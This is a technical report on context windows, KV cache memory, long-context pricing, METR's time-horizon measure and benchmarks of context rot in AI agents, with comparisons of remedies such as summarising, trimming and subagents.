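# How long one AI instance can think productively: context windows, memory and the choice between long runs and many copies

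## Instances, context windows and what counts as productive thinking

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. To produce the next token, the model processes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the end. It then repeats the process with the longer text. The model produces answers, computer code and long chains of reasoning this way.

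What a model computes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that ordinarily stay fixed once people start using the model. They store everything the model learned in training, from French grammar to the habits of Python programmers. The context is the text the model is given to work from, including the user's question, any documents, the output of any tools and everything the model has written so far, including its own reasoning. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. In this report, a "window" is one filling of that space, from a fresh start until the software around the model (the harness) summarises, clears or abandons it.

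An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, but none has access to the others' work unless the harness copies text between them. The same is true of instances that run one after another, because every fresh context window starts with only the weights and whatever text the model is given. Suppose an instance spends Monday on a bug, tries four repairs and finds out why each one fails. On Tuesday a new instance opens the same program. It has the code and a general knowledge of programming from its weights, but no record of the four repairs, so it may well begin by trying the first one again.

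*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification of one of its strongest models, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and at most 128,000 for output in any one response. The full window holds nearly 790,000 English words, more than *War and Peace*, and a single response could be as long as a novel. The model's training data end on 30 April 2026, so it can learn about later events only through the window.

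In a long job, the input limit is the one that matters, because each finished response becomes part of the input for the next. An instance that writes 3,000 tokens and gets back 2,000 tokens of tool results at every step reaches 922,000 tokens of input after about 184 steps, which is not many for a large programming task. Before that, once a request has more than 272,000 tokens of input, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request. The way models compute and the cost of memory limit how large developers make context windows.

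### Tokens, hours and human time

The length of an AI's work can be measured by the tokens it generates, the hours that pass while it runs, or the time a skilled person would have needed for the same task. People often use these measures interchangeably, though they can differ by a factor of ten or more, so a report that an AI "worked for thirty hours" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

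Tokens can be converted into hours if the model writes without pausing. At 50 tokens a second, a million tokens take about five and a half hours, and GPT-6 Astra's longest permitted response takes 43 minutes. The rate varies a good deal. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its leading public model, advertises a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster. A model that went from 50 to 125 tokens a second would write a million tokens in about two and a quarter hours. Real runs are also full of pauses. An instance that starts an eight-hour simulation and then reads a one-line result has run for eight hours but done very little thinking.

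Anthropic claimed that its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could stay on a task for 30 hours. In *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread about the claim, one commenter objected that anyone can get 30 hours of continuous, coherent work out of an old model by making it generate tokens slowly enough. Another put Sonnet 4.5's score at 113 minutes of human time. The figures are compatible because the score measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. A reader who took the 30 hours as a measure of difficulty would overestimate the model about sixteenfold.

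Adding more instances weakens the link further. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Claude Fable 5.2 ran loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A subagent is an instance that another instance starts, with a fresh context, to do one part of a job. A single instance writing continuously for three days at 50 tokens a second would produce about 13 million tokens, enough to fill GPT-6 Astra's context window twelve times. A thousand subagents at the same speed would produce 180 million in an hour. So we can't tell from "ran for days" how many instances did the work or how much any one of them wrote, and we can learn little from it about how long a single line of thought stayed coherent.

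### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's best-known chart uses this measure.

The procedure, as laid out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings it falls back on expert estimates. It then sets an AI agent, meaning a model with a harness and tools, to work on more than a hundred such tasks, with six independent runs at each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In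 its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half.

METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was only 25 minutes. Those two points imply a k of about 0.8, a shallow curve on which GPT-5 would still have nearly one chance in four of completing a ten-hour task. The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

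The 2025 paper put the best models of its day, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. The latest published figure is about a working week, from METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra is among the models at that level and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes a little over four doublings.

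The week is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. METR's collection has few long tasks, and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help, although its full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

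Equal steps on the scale are also not equally difficult for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The fitted difficulty curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. The curve climbs after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

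The measured horizon also depends on the tasks. METR's are self-contained and well specified, and a program can usually check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. For 1 September 2026, the projection gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's internal figure was 133 times smaller and Google's 177 times smaller, or roughly 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Because the comparison is with an extrapolation from a general capability index, it doesn't show that METR's own measurements are wrong. METR would also expect some of the gap. Its human testers start each task with about as much context as a new hire, whereas employees doing real work draw on months of conversations and familiarity with the code. METR has also found that agents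 do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

The November update partly covered such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer.

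According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the measure does not show how long an AI can act alone. It also counts only work whose parts depend on one another. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or instances could divide them up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that only somebody who remembers what has already failed can understand.

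### Running on and getting somewhere

Debugging also shows why a token count is a poor guide to progress. An instance can keep writing for as long as its harness allows, whether it is getting closer to the fault, trying a repair it already tried two hours ago, or repeatedly rechecking a part that was never broken. From the outside these runs look much the same, because they all produce fluent text at 50 tokens a second.

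Thinking is productive as long as further tokens still raise the chance of solving the problem. One way to measure this is to run a model many times on the same problem, stop the runs at different points and count how many have a correct solution. If 20% have one at 100,000 tokens and 35% at 200,000, the second 100,000 tokens were productive. If the share is still 35% at 400,000, the last 200,000 were not. The share can even drop if the model abandons correct answers. How long thinking stays productive depends on the model and the kind of problem, and it can't be judged well from one run. A model that gets muddled could stall halfway through its first context window, while one that takes good enough notes could keep making progress through twenty.

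After METR tests a model, it checks whether the agent had enough tokens. An agent that failed because it ran out might have succeeded with a larger budget, whereas one that failed with plenty left had stopped making progress or wrongly decided that it was finished.

Some evidence suggests that this ability is partly separate from a model's general quality. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a fixed body of text. On OpenAI's own code, the loss of its models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, yet broad indexes of what the finished models can do show no matching jump. METR suggested an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, summarised by the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Besides how well they predict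 text, models may differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens. Since a model can write as much as it needs on the indexes, gains in that skill could raise its scores while its prediction barely improves. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less strictly than its reports. It fits with an account from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has said that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success, brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss. If the hypothesis is right, developers can train a model to think productively for longer without making it much better at predicting the next token.

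How far they should want to is a question about resources. A fixed amount of computing power can run more instances or let fewer of them run longer. With a budget of ten million tokens, a single line of work would overflow a context window of GPT-6 Astra's size at least nine times, and each time, any findings not carried into the next window would be lost. A hundred instances with 100,000 tokens apiece would never come near the limit, but none of them could build on what another had found. That wouldn't matter for a thousand separate sums, but it could be a severe disadvantage in the debugging job, unless the single long run lost just as much between windows.

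## What limits the size of a context window

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which each new token can draw directly on every earlier token in the window. This lets an instance use a detail it came across 300,000 tokens ago. It also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the model has to keep data about all those tokens in fast memory and go through it again for each token it writes. The same demands determine how many instances a developer can run at once.

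### Attention and the KV cache

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in turn. Attention is the step in each layer that brings in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the token, the key encodes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value encodes the information itself.

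The layer then scores the newest token's query against the key of every earlier token, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the new token's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key. Suppose an instance debugging a program reads early on that a time limit is 30 seconds, and much later has to write that number. Its query should then match the keys of the tokens that state the limit. Those tokens get most of the weight, and their values carry the "30" forward. Real models repeat this procedure across many layers, each with many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the procedure with their own matrices.

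A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as more text is added. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value (KV) cache. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the 999,999 earlier tokens to write the millionth, then repeat that work for the next token. With it, the model processes only the newest token, although it still has to compare that token's query with every stored key.

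Writing n tokens this way takes about n²/2 comparisons in each head. That is 500 billion for one text of a million tokens, but only 5 billion for a hundred separate texts of 10,000 tokens, also a million tokens in total. So even without counting memory, full attention needs far more computation for one long run than for many short ones of the same total length.

### Memory per token

Meta published the dimensions of its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B along with the weights, so anyone can work out the size of its cache. The model has 126 layers. Each stores eight sets of keys and values, every key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes two bytes:

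126 layers × 2 (key and value) × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

Llama 3.1 405B stores about half a megabyte of keys and values for every token. Its full window of 128,000 tokens takes 66 GB, and a million tokens would take 516 GB. Meta had already reduced the memory needed by having 128 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, a million tokens would need more than 8,000 GB.

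At four characters a token, a million tokens of text take up about 4 MB, so the 516 GB cache is some 129,000 times larger than the text it represents. The cache holds processed information about each token from 126 layers, and the chips need to reach all of it quickly. To write 50 tokens a second with a million tokens in context, the machine would have to read the whole cache 50 times a second. That is 26 terabytes a second for a single instance, close to the combined peak memory speed of eight Nvidia H100s, the chip on which Meta trained the model.

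A machine with 516 GB free after loading the model's weights can hold one instance with a million tokens of context, ten with 100,000 or a hundred with 10,000. The same trade-off applies to much smaller models. In *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, the programmer Simon Willison reports Alibaba's memory requirements for two of its open models from January 2025. To process a million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model needs at least 120 GB of graphics memory, although its weights take up only about 15 GB, and the 14-billion-parameter model needs at least 320 GB.

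Developers have since cut the cache drastically. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes an open-weight model with a million-token window in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its cache takes 890 bytes a token, and the published settings show where the figure comes from:

- A single stored vector of 512 numbers serves as both key and value. At four bits a number, plus scaling factors, it takes 288 bytes. A short search tag adds 68, which makes 356 bytes an entry.
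- The first two of the 40 layers use only the most recent 128 tokens, so their storage doesn't grow with the text.
- Of the next 18 layers, three store entries, each covering two tokens. That is one and a half entries per token, which the other 15 layers reuse.
- The last 20 layers all share one set of entries, with one entry per token.

The total is 2.5 entries of 356 bytes, or 890 bytes. DeepSeek's first model needed about 437 times as much. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an intermediate design that cut the cache to about 2% of what a model with the same number of layers would need under Llama's scheme.

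| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens | Million-token contexts in 516 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 516 KB | 516 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | about 5 KB | about 5 GB | about 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB | about 580 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash achieves this saving even though its main network has 552 billion parameters, more than Llama's 405 billion. Longer contexts still mean fewer instances per machine, but on these figures memory alone no longer forces a choice between one long run and a handful of short ones. DeepSeek nevertheless describes storing and moving caches as a main bottleneck in serving agents, because agents' histories are long and the company keeps each one on disk for at least 72 hours in case the agent resumes.

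### The cost of rereading

Agents pay for long contexts over and over, because the whole history goes back in as input at every turn, that is, each time the agent gets a tool's result and continues. If each turn adds a tokens, and the agent starts a fresh window every r turns, then over n turns it processes

a × n × (r + 1) / 2

tokens of input. Take an agent that adds 2,000 tokens a turn for 500 turns. In a single window it ends with a history of a million tokens, having processed 250.5 million along the way. If it starts afresh every 100 turns, the figure is 50.5 million.

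Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, but only $0.20 per million for tokens that it can read from a stored KV cache. The difference changes the picture:

| | Input processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window for all 500 turns | 250.5 million tokens | $2,004 | about $60 |
| Fresh window every 100 turns | 50.5 million tokens | $404 | about $20 |

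The last column includes about $10 for processing and storing the million new tokens the first time, at the usual rate of 1.25 times the input price in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The table leaves out the summary each fresh window would need to start from. If the model itself wrote half of the new tokens, its output would add another $20 to every figure. The single long window costs $1,600 more than the five short ones without caching, and $40 more with it. An agent that forgets something important at a reset and spends an hour rediscovering it can easily cancel the $40 saving.

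Real usage is similar. Willison published a tally of agent sessions in which the model read 57.6 million tokens from the cache and wrote about 300,000, or roughly 190 read for each one written. Caching saved $516.62.

The discount applies only if the agent takes its next turn before the cache expires. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and a one-hour version costs twice the input price to store. Both will expire if an agent waits eight hours for a simulation. With 800,000 tokens in its window, its next turn then costs about $8 in input, compared with 16 cents if the cache were still available.

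Cached rates have also been falling quickly. Anthropic cut them from $1 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 to $0.25 for Fable 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.1*), then to $0.20 for Fable 5.2.

Some other providers charge more per token for long prompts, as Anthropic did until March 2026. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $6 per million input tokens instead of $3 once a request to Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 passed 200,000 tokens. Google doubled the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro from $2 to $4 above 200,000 tokens and raised the output price from $12 to $18. OpenAI applies its surcharge on long requests to cached input as well, so rereading 800,000 cached tokens costs $1.60 a turn on GPT-6 Astra, ten times the price on Fable 5.2. These prices may not reflect the providers' costs, since a provider may charge more simply because customers will pay. But a developer building on GPT-6 Astra has a much stronger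 reason to reset the context early than one building on Claude.

### From 128,000 tokens to ten million

Context windows grew very fast and then largely stopped growing. Steven Johnson, who works on Google's NotebookLM, recalled in a remark quoted by Willison that the product could fit about 1,500 words into its context in the summer of 2022 and 1.5 million by November 2024. Most of that growth came in one step. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a standard window of 128,000 tokens, up from 30,720 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also announced a limited preview at a million tokens and research results at ten million. Anthropic's Claude 3 followed in March 2024 with 200,000 tokens, and more than a million for selected customers.

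Other developers took longer to reach a million tokens. Alibaba released open models with a million-token window in January 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 1,047,576 input tokens that April, and Anthropic made a million-token version of Claude Sonnet 4 available to its larger customers in August.

Meta claimed the longest window, ten million tokens, for Llama 4 Scout, an open model it released in April 2025. It had trained Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so the claim relied on the model handling texts about forty times longer than any in its training. Training is a separate limit, because a model learns to use distant text only if its developer pays to train it on long sequences. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion tokens of its training data, and lengthened them to a million only for the last 11 trillion.

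In late 2026 the leading developers' models still have context windows of about a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.1 has a million, slightly fewer than GPT-6 Astra. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reported in November that the preview of Alibaba's flagship also has a million. But the amount a model can write in one response has grown. Gemini 1.5 Pro could produce 8,192 tokens, while Google Cloud lists a limit of a million for Gemini 4.

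Smaller companies advertise far longer windows. The startup Refiant launched Protea in July with an advertised window of 10 million tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). A research prototype from the company Magic had a 100-million-token window as early as August 2024, according to LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters*.

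The cache per token has shrunk several hundredfold at DeepSeek, so memory can't be the whole reason the big developers have kept context windows near a million tokens for almost three years. They seem to have used much of the saving to lower prices instead. A longer window is also less useful than its size suggests if the model uses it badly, and performance on many tasks drops well before the window is full.

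### Alternatives to full attention

Sparse attention keeps an entry for every stretch of text but reads only a few of them at each step. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about half the layers merge every four tokens into one entry. A lightweight component called the indexer scores all the entries against the new token, and the layer attends only to the 1,024 with the highest scores. With a million tokens in context, that is 0.4% of the 250,000 entries. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of the entries, about 7,800 at that length. Every layer also attends to the most recent 128 tokens unmerged, since nearby words usually matter most.

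DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash narrows the search further. In the second half of the network, only the first indexer scans the entire context, and it passes at most 16,384 candidates to the later ones. As a result, increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter.

The drawback is that a layer can use only what its indexer selects. If the indexer ranks a crucial line 2,000th, the line contributes nothing at that layer, whereas full attention would have given it some weight. Merging also loses detail, because a single vector can't preserve the exact wording of 128 tokens. These losses seem to be small in practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model is on par with closed frontier models on standard agent tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The model was behind much larger models on scientific tasks,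 a gap that DeepSeek links to expert knowledge rather than attention.

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. It replaces the exponential in the formula above with a function φ that the model can apply to queries and keys separately. The sum over earlier tokens then becomes one matrix,

S = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ

and each new token simply adds its own term to S. The matrix never grows, so the ten-millionth token costs no more than the tenth. But the contributions of all the earlier tokens now lie on top of one another. Once there are many more of them than the matrix has rows, the model can no longer recover each one cleanly. An instance in a long debugging job might retain the gist of what it has tried and lose the exact error code.

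Recurrent models make a similar trade-off. They carry a fixed-size block of numbers, the state, and update it after every token according to learned rules about what to keep and what to let fade. LLM Reference lists the context window of RWKV-6 Finch 14B, a recurrent model from September 2024, as "infinite" because the model has no KV cache and no cap on tokens. This means only that the model can keep reading indefinitely, while its state stays the same size after ten million tokens as after a thousand, like a running summary that can never get longer.

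For that reason many designers combine the two approaches. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers hybrids such as Griffin, which mixes recurrent layers with attention to nearby tokens, and Samba and Zamba, which mix attention with another family of recurrent layers. In designs that keep some full attention, the recurrent layers store the gist in little memory and the attention layers can retrieve exact details. The attention layers still need a cache, though. If a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B kept ordinary attention in a tenth of its layers, the cache for a million tokens would take about 52 GB instead of 516 GB.

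Researchers still disagree about which low-compute component works best. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper titled "Sliding-window beats linear attention", and DeepSeek's choice of a 128-token window in every layer also suggests that sliding windows work better.

The strongest results for very long windows in 2026 come from sparse attention. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a model with a four-million-token window that uses the same computation per token at any length. The model starts to answer after 10.28 seconds when given a million tokens and after 45 seconds when given four million, about 4.4 times as long. With full attention, the number of comparisons would grow sixteenfold.

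Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, which is mostly a test of finding and tracking items planted in long synthetic texts. That is good evidence that sparse selection can find the right passage among millions of tokens. A debugging agent also has to notice which of its earlier findings matter now without being told what to look for, and RULER measures that ability much less directly.

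## How well models use a nearly full window

A model can't use text that no longer fits in its context window. Even when the window isn't full, the model can overlook a passage, confuse it with a similar one or stop looking too early. Context rot is the fall in a model's performance as its context grows, even before the window is full. The effective context length is how much of the window a model can fill before its performance on a given task drops.

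One model can have very different effective context lengths for different tasks. It might find a quoted sentence among 900,000 tokens, yet start repeating failed fixes 80,000 tokens into a debugging job. A larger window wouldn't help with the debugging, because most of the existing one was still empty when the repetition began.

### What a long context demands

Finding a passage by its wording is the easiest task for a model with a nearly full window. In the standard needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides one sentence, the needle, in a long document and asks the model about it. In an example from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is what the best writing advice from a college classmate was, and the needle gives the classmate's best tip as writing every week. The question and needle share most of their words, and by 2025 models had near-perfect scores on such tests.

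Finding a passage by its meaning is harder, especially among similar passages. One question in the benchmark NoLiMa is which character has been to Helsinki. The only relevant sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma made its question about the best tip from a college classmate harder by adding similar tips to the document: one from a college professor, one from a high school classmate, and one that the writer no longer considers the best.

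Other tasks require the model to combine many scattered facts. An agent might have to compile a student's exam timetable from course announcements and emails, match each exam to its course on a separate page, leave out courses the student is exempt from, and sort the result by start time. Overlooking one email can make the timetable wrong.

Debugging involves all of this. The agent can look up the time limit by name, but it has to recognise that "the page hangs under load" may describe the same fault as "the request timed out". It also has to infer from four failed repairs, spread over 300,000 tokens, that the fault is somewhere else.

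### From "Lost in the Middle" to Chroma's 18 models

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models often overlook information in the middle of a long input. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed the overlap in wording between the question and the fact the model had to find, and performance fell at much shorter input lengths. *CORVUS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites *NoLiMa* as evidence that effective context length can be much shorter than the advertised window.

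Chroma popularised the term context rot in July 2025 with tests of 18 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company makes a search database for AI applications, so it benefits if developers decide to put less into the window. But its tests were carefully designed. The main experiments kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of other text, using eight input lengths and eleven needle positions, for a total of 194,480 model calls.

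Performance fell as the input got longer in every experiment. It fell faster when the needle resembled the question less, even though the better models could answer those questions in short documents. Adding one near miss lowered scores, and adding four lowered them further. Claude models tended to say they could not find the information, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Unlike the 2023 paper, Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position.

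Chroma ran two other experiments that were closer to ordinary use. In the first, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant 300 or so. Every model did better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question by saying it lacked the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, though the history included both. In the second experiment, models copied lists of up to 10,000 words in which all but one word were the same. The copies got worse as the lists got longer. At 5,000 words, the small model Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote unrelated text about needing a break.

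Oddly, all 18 models found the needle more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order. Chroma did not explain this or claim to know what causes context rot in general.

### MRCR, and what a score of 96% means

The best-known current measure is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The input is a long synthetic conversation in which a user asks for one short text after another, repeating some requests word for word. In an example from *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), the requests include a scene from a play, a letter about erasers and several riddles about cars. At the end, the model has to reproduce the sixth riddle about cars, with a random string of letters in front of it. The eight-needle version contains eight identical requests.

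The score is the similarity between the model's text and the correct one:

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. A copy that breaks off after nine tenths of the riddle scores 2 × 0.9 / 1.9, or about 95%. A model's result is the average over many conversations, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were perfect.

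In September 2025, the best score in Mai and Attia's comparison was 25.6%, on inputs of at most 128,000 tokens. OpenAI has since published scores for its own models on MRCR v2, which corrects faulty answers in about 5% of the tasks. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model (eight needles) | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
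|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

No model in Mai and Attia's comparison reached 26% at 128,000 tokens. A year later, OpenAI had a model that was nearly perfect at several times that length. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the ongoing difficulties of long contexts.

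He is probably right about this particular skill. But MRCR, like RULER, doesn't test whether a model can notice which old findings matter, because the final request specifies exactly what to retrieve and the model only has to count and copy. The conversation is also supplied whole, so it contains none of the model's own failed attempts.

Other scores from the same GPT-5.2 announcement suggest that MRCR is a poor guide to related skills. In BrowseComp Long Context, the model answers difficult research questions with the search results already in its prompt. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 89.8%, even though GPT-5.2 had gained 47 points on MRCR. On ordinary BrowseComp, where the model has to do the searching itself, the two models scored 50.8% and 65.8%. These scores are lower partly because the right pages are hard to find, and perhaps also because of what a long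 search does to the context.

### Tests on agent work

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured how agents' performance changes as the amount of material grows. The exam timetable above is one of their 15 tasks. For each task, they varied the total length of the emails, tables and other records the agent needed to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and kept the instructions the same. Each model made 75 attempts at each size, and a program checked whether the final result was right.

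| Model | Context window | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400K | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Some of this decline comes from the limit on window size rather than context rot. At the 128K size, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so the harness cut older text and the model had to look things up again. Gemini 3 Flash is clearer evidence of context rot. Its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, less than a tenth of its window, yet its success rate had already fallen to a third of its 8K level.

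Zeng and colleagues read through the failures. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop's catalogue, found none that met the criteria and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. Agents also ignored instructions about column names and left out exams that appeared only in emails. Once the material passed about 96,000 tokens, most models did not read more of it as the total grew.

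The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, because bigger timetable tasks also have more courses. An agent that handles each exam correctly 98% of the time would get a ten-exam timetable right 82% of the time and a hundred-exam one only 13% of the time, even with perfect use of its context. The best remedy in the study fits this explanation. It let the model write a program that called the tools, and a loop goes through page 2 as reliably as page 1. That raised GPT-5.2 from 29 successes in 75 to 37. Replacing the history with a summary gave 27, which is too close to 29 to mean much.

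Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that answer research questions by searching and reading documents for up to 100 turns. They tested four open models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three benchmarks. They sorted the runs by whether the agent gave up, answered while its reasoning showed unresolved doubt, answered confidently, or ran out of turns or space. They call a run an inconclusive search failure if the agent gave up or gave a wrong answer that it doubted.

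On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended this way, and none of them ran out of turns or space. The agents stopped early even on questions that the same model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, so difficulty alone can't explain it. Prompting the agents up to twice per run to keep searching barely changed the rate, which went from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7.

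The old searches seem to be part of the problem. Xia and colleagues had another model label each step as making progress or struggling. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps generally ended inconclusively more often. Among runs with a similar share of struggling steps, longer runs generally ended inconclusively more often. A context full of dead ends may make a model more likely to give up, much as errors that a model adds to its own context can lead to more errors.

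The researchers then compared seven ways of keeping the context short. Summarizing replaces the history with a condensed version. Trimming deletes old tool results. Isolation hands part of the search to a subagent, which returns only a summary of its findings. The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks.

| Remedy | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
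| Summary every ten turns | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summary when the agent is struggling | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Delete all tool results but the last | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keep tool results only from the last three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Keep the last three turns, and summarise at a set length | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Subagents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Every remedy scored five to ten points higher than no remedy, and most were within a point or two of one another. The clearest difference was in subagents, which were the best remedy for Qwen3.5, the stronger agent, and the worst for GLM-4.7. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness that encouraged subagents. Its success rate fell from 34.0% to 26.7%, partly because it started subagents without the tools they needed.

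The remedies work by making the agents search for longer. With subagents, Qwen3.5 made 57 tool calls per BrowseComp question instead of 22, and its inconclusive failures fell from 53.4% to 6.4%. But 30.4% of its runs ended without any answer, so it would probably need a bigger budget to get the full gain. Summarising earlier had a similar effect. When Qwen3.5 summarised every 32,000 tokens, an eighth of its window, it had inconclusive failures in 2.4% of runs, compared with 20.2% when it summarised every 64,000. Accuracy was similar, at 46.6% and 45.0%, because many more runs ran out of turns at 32,000.

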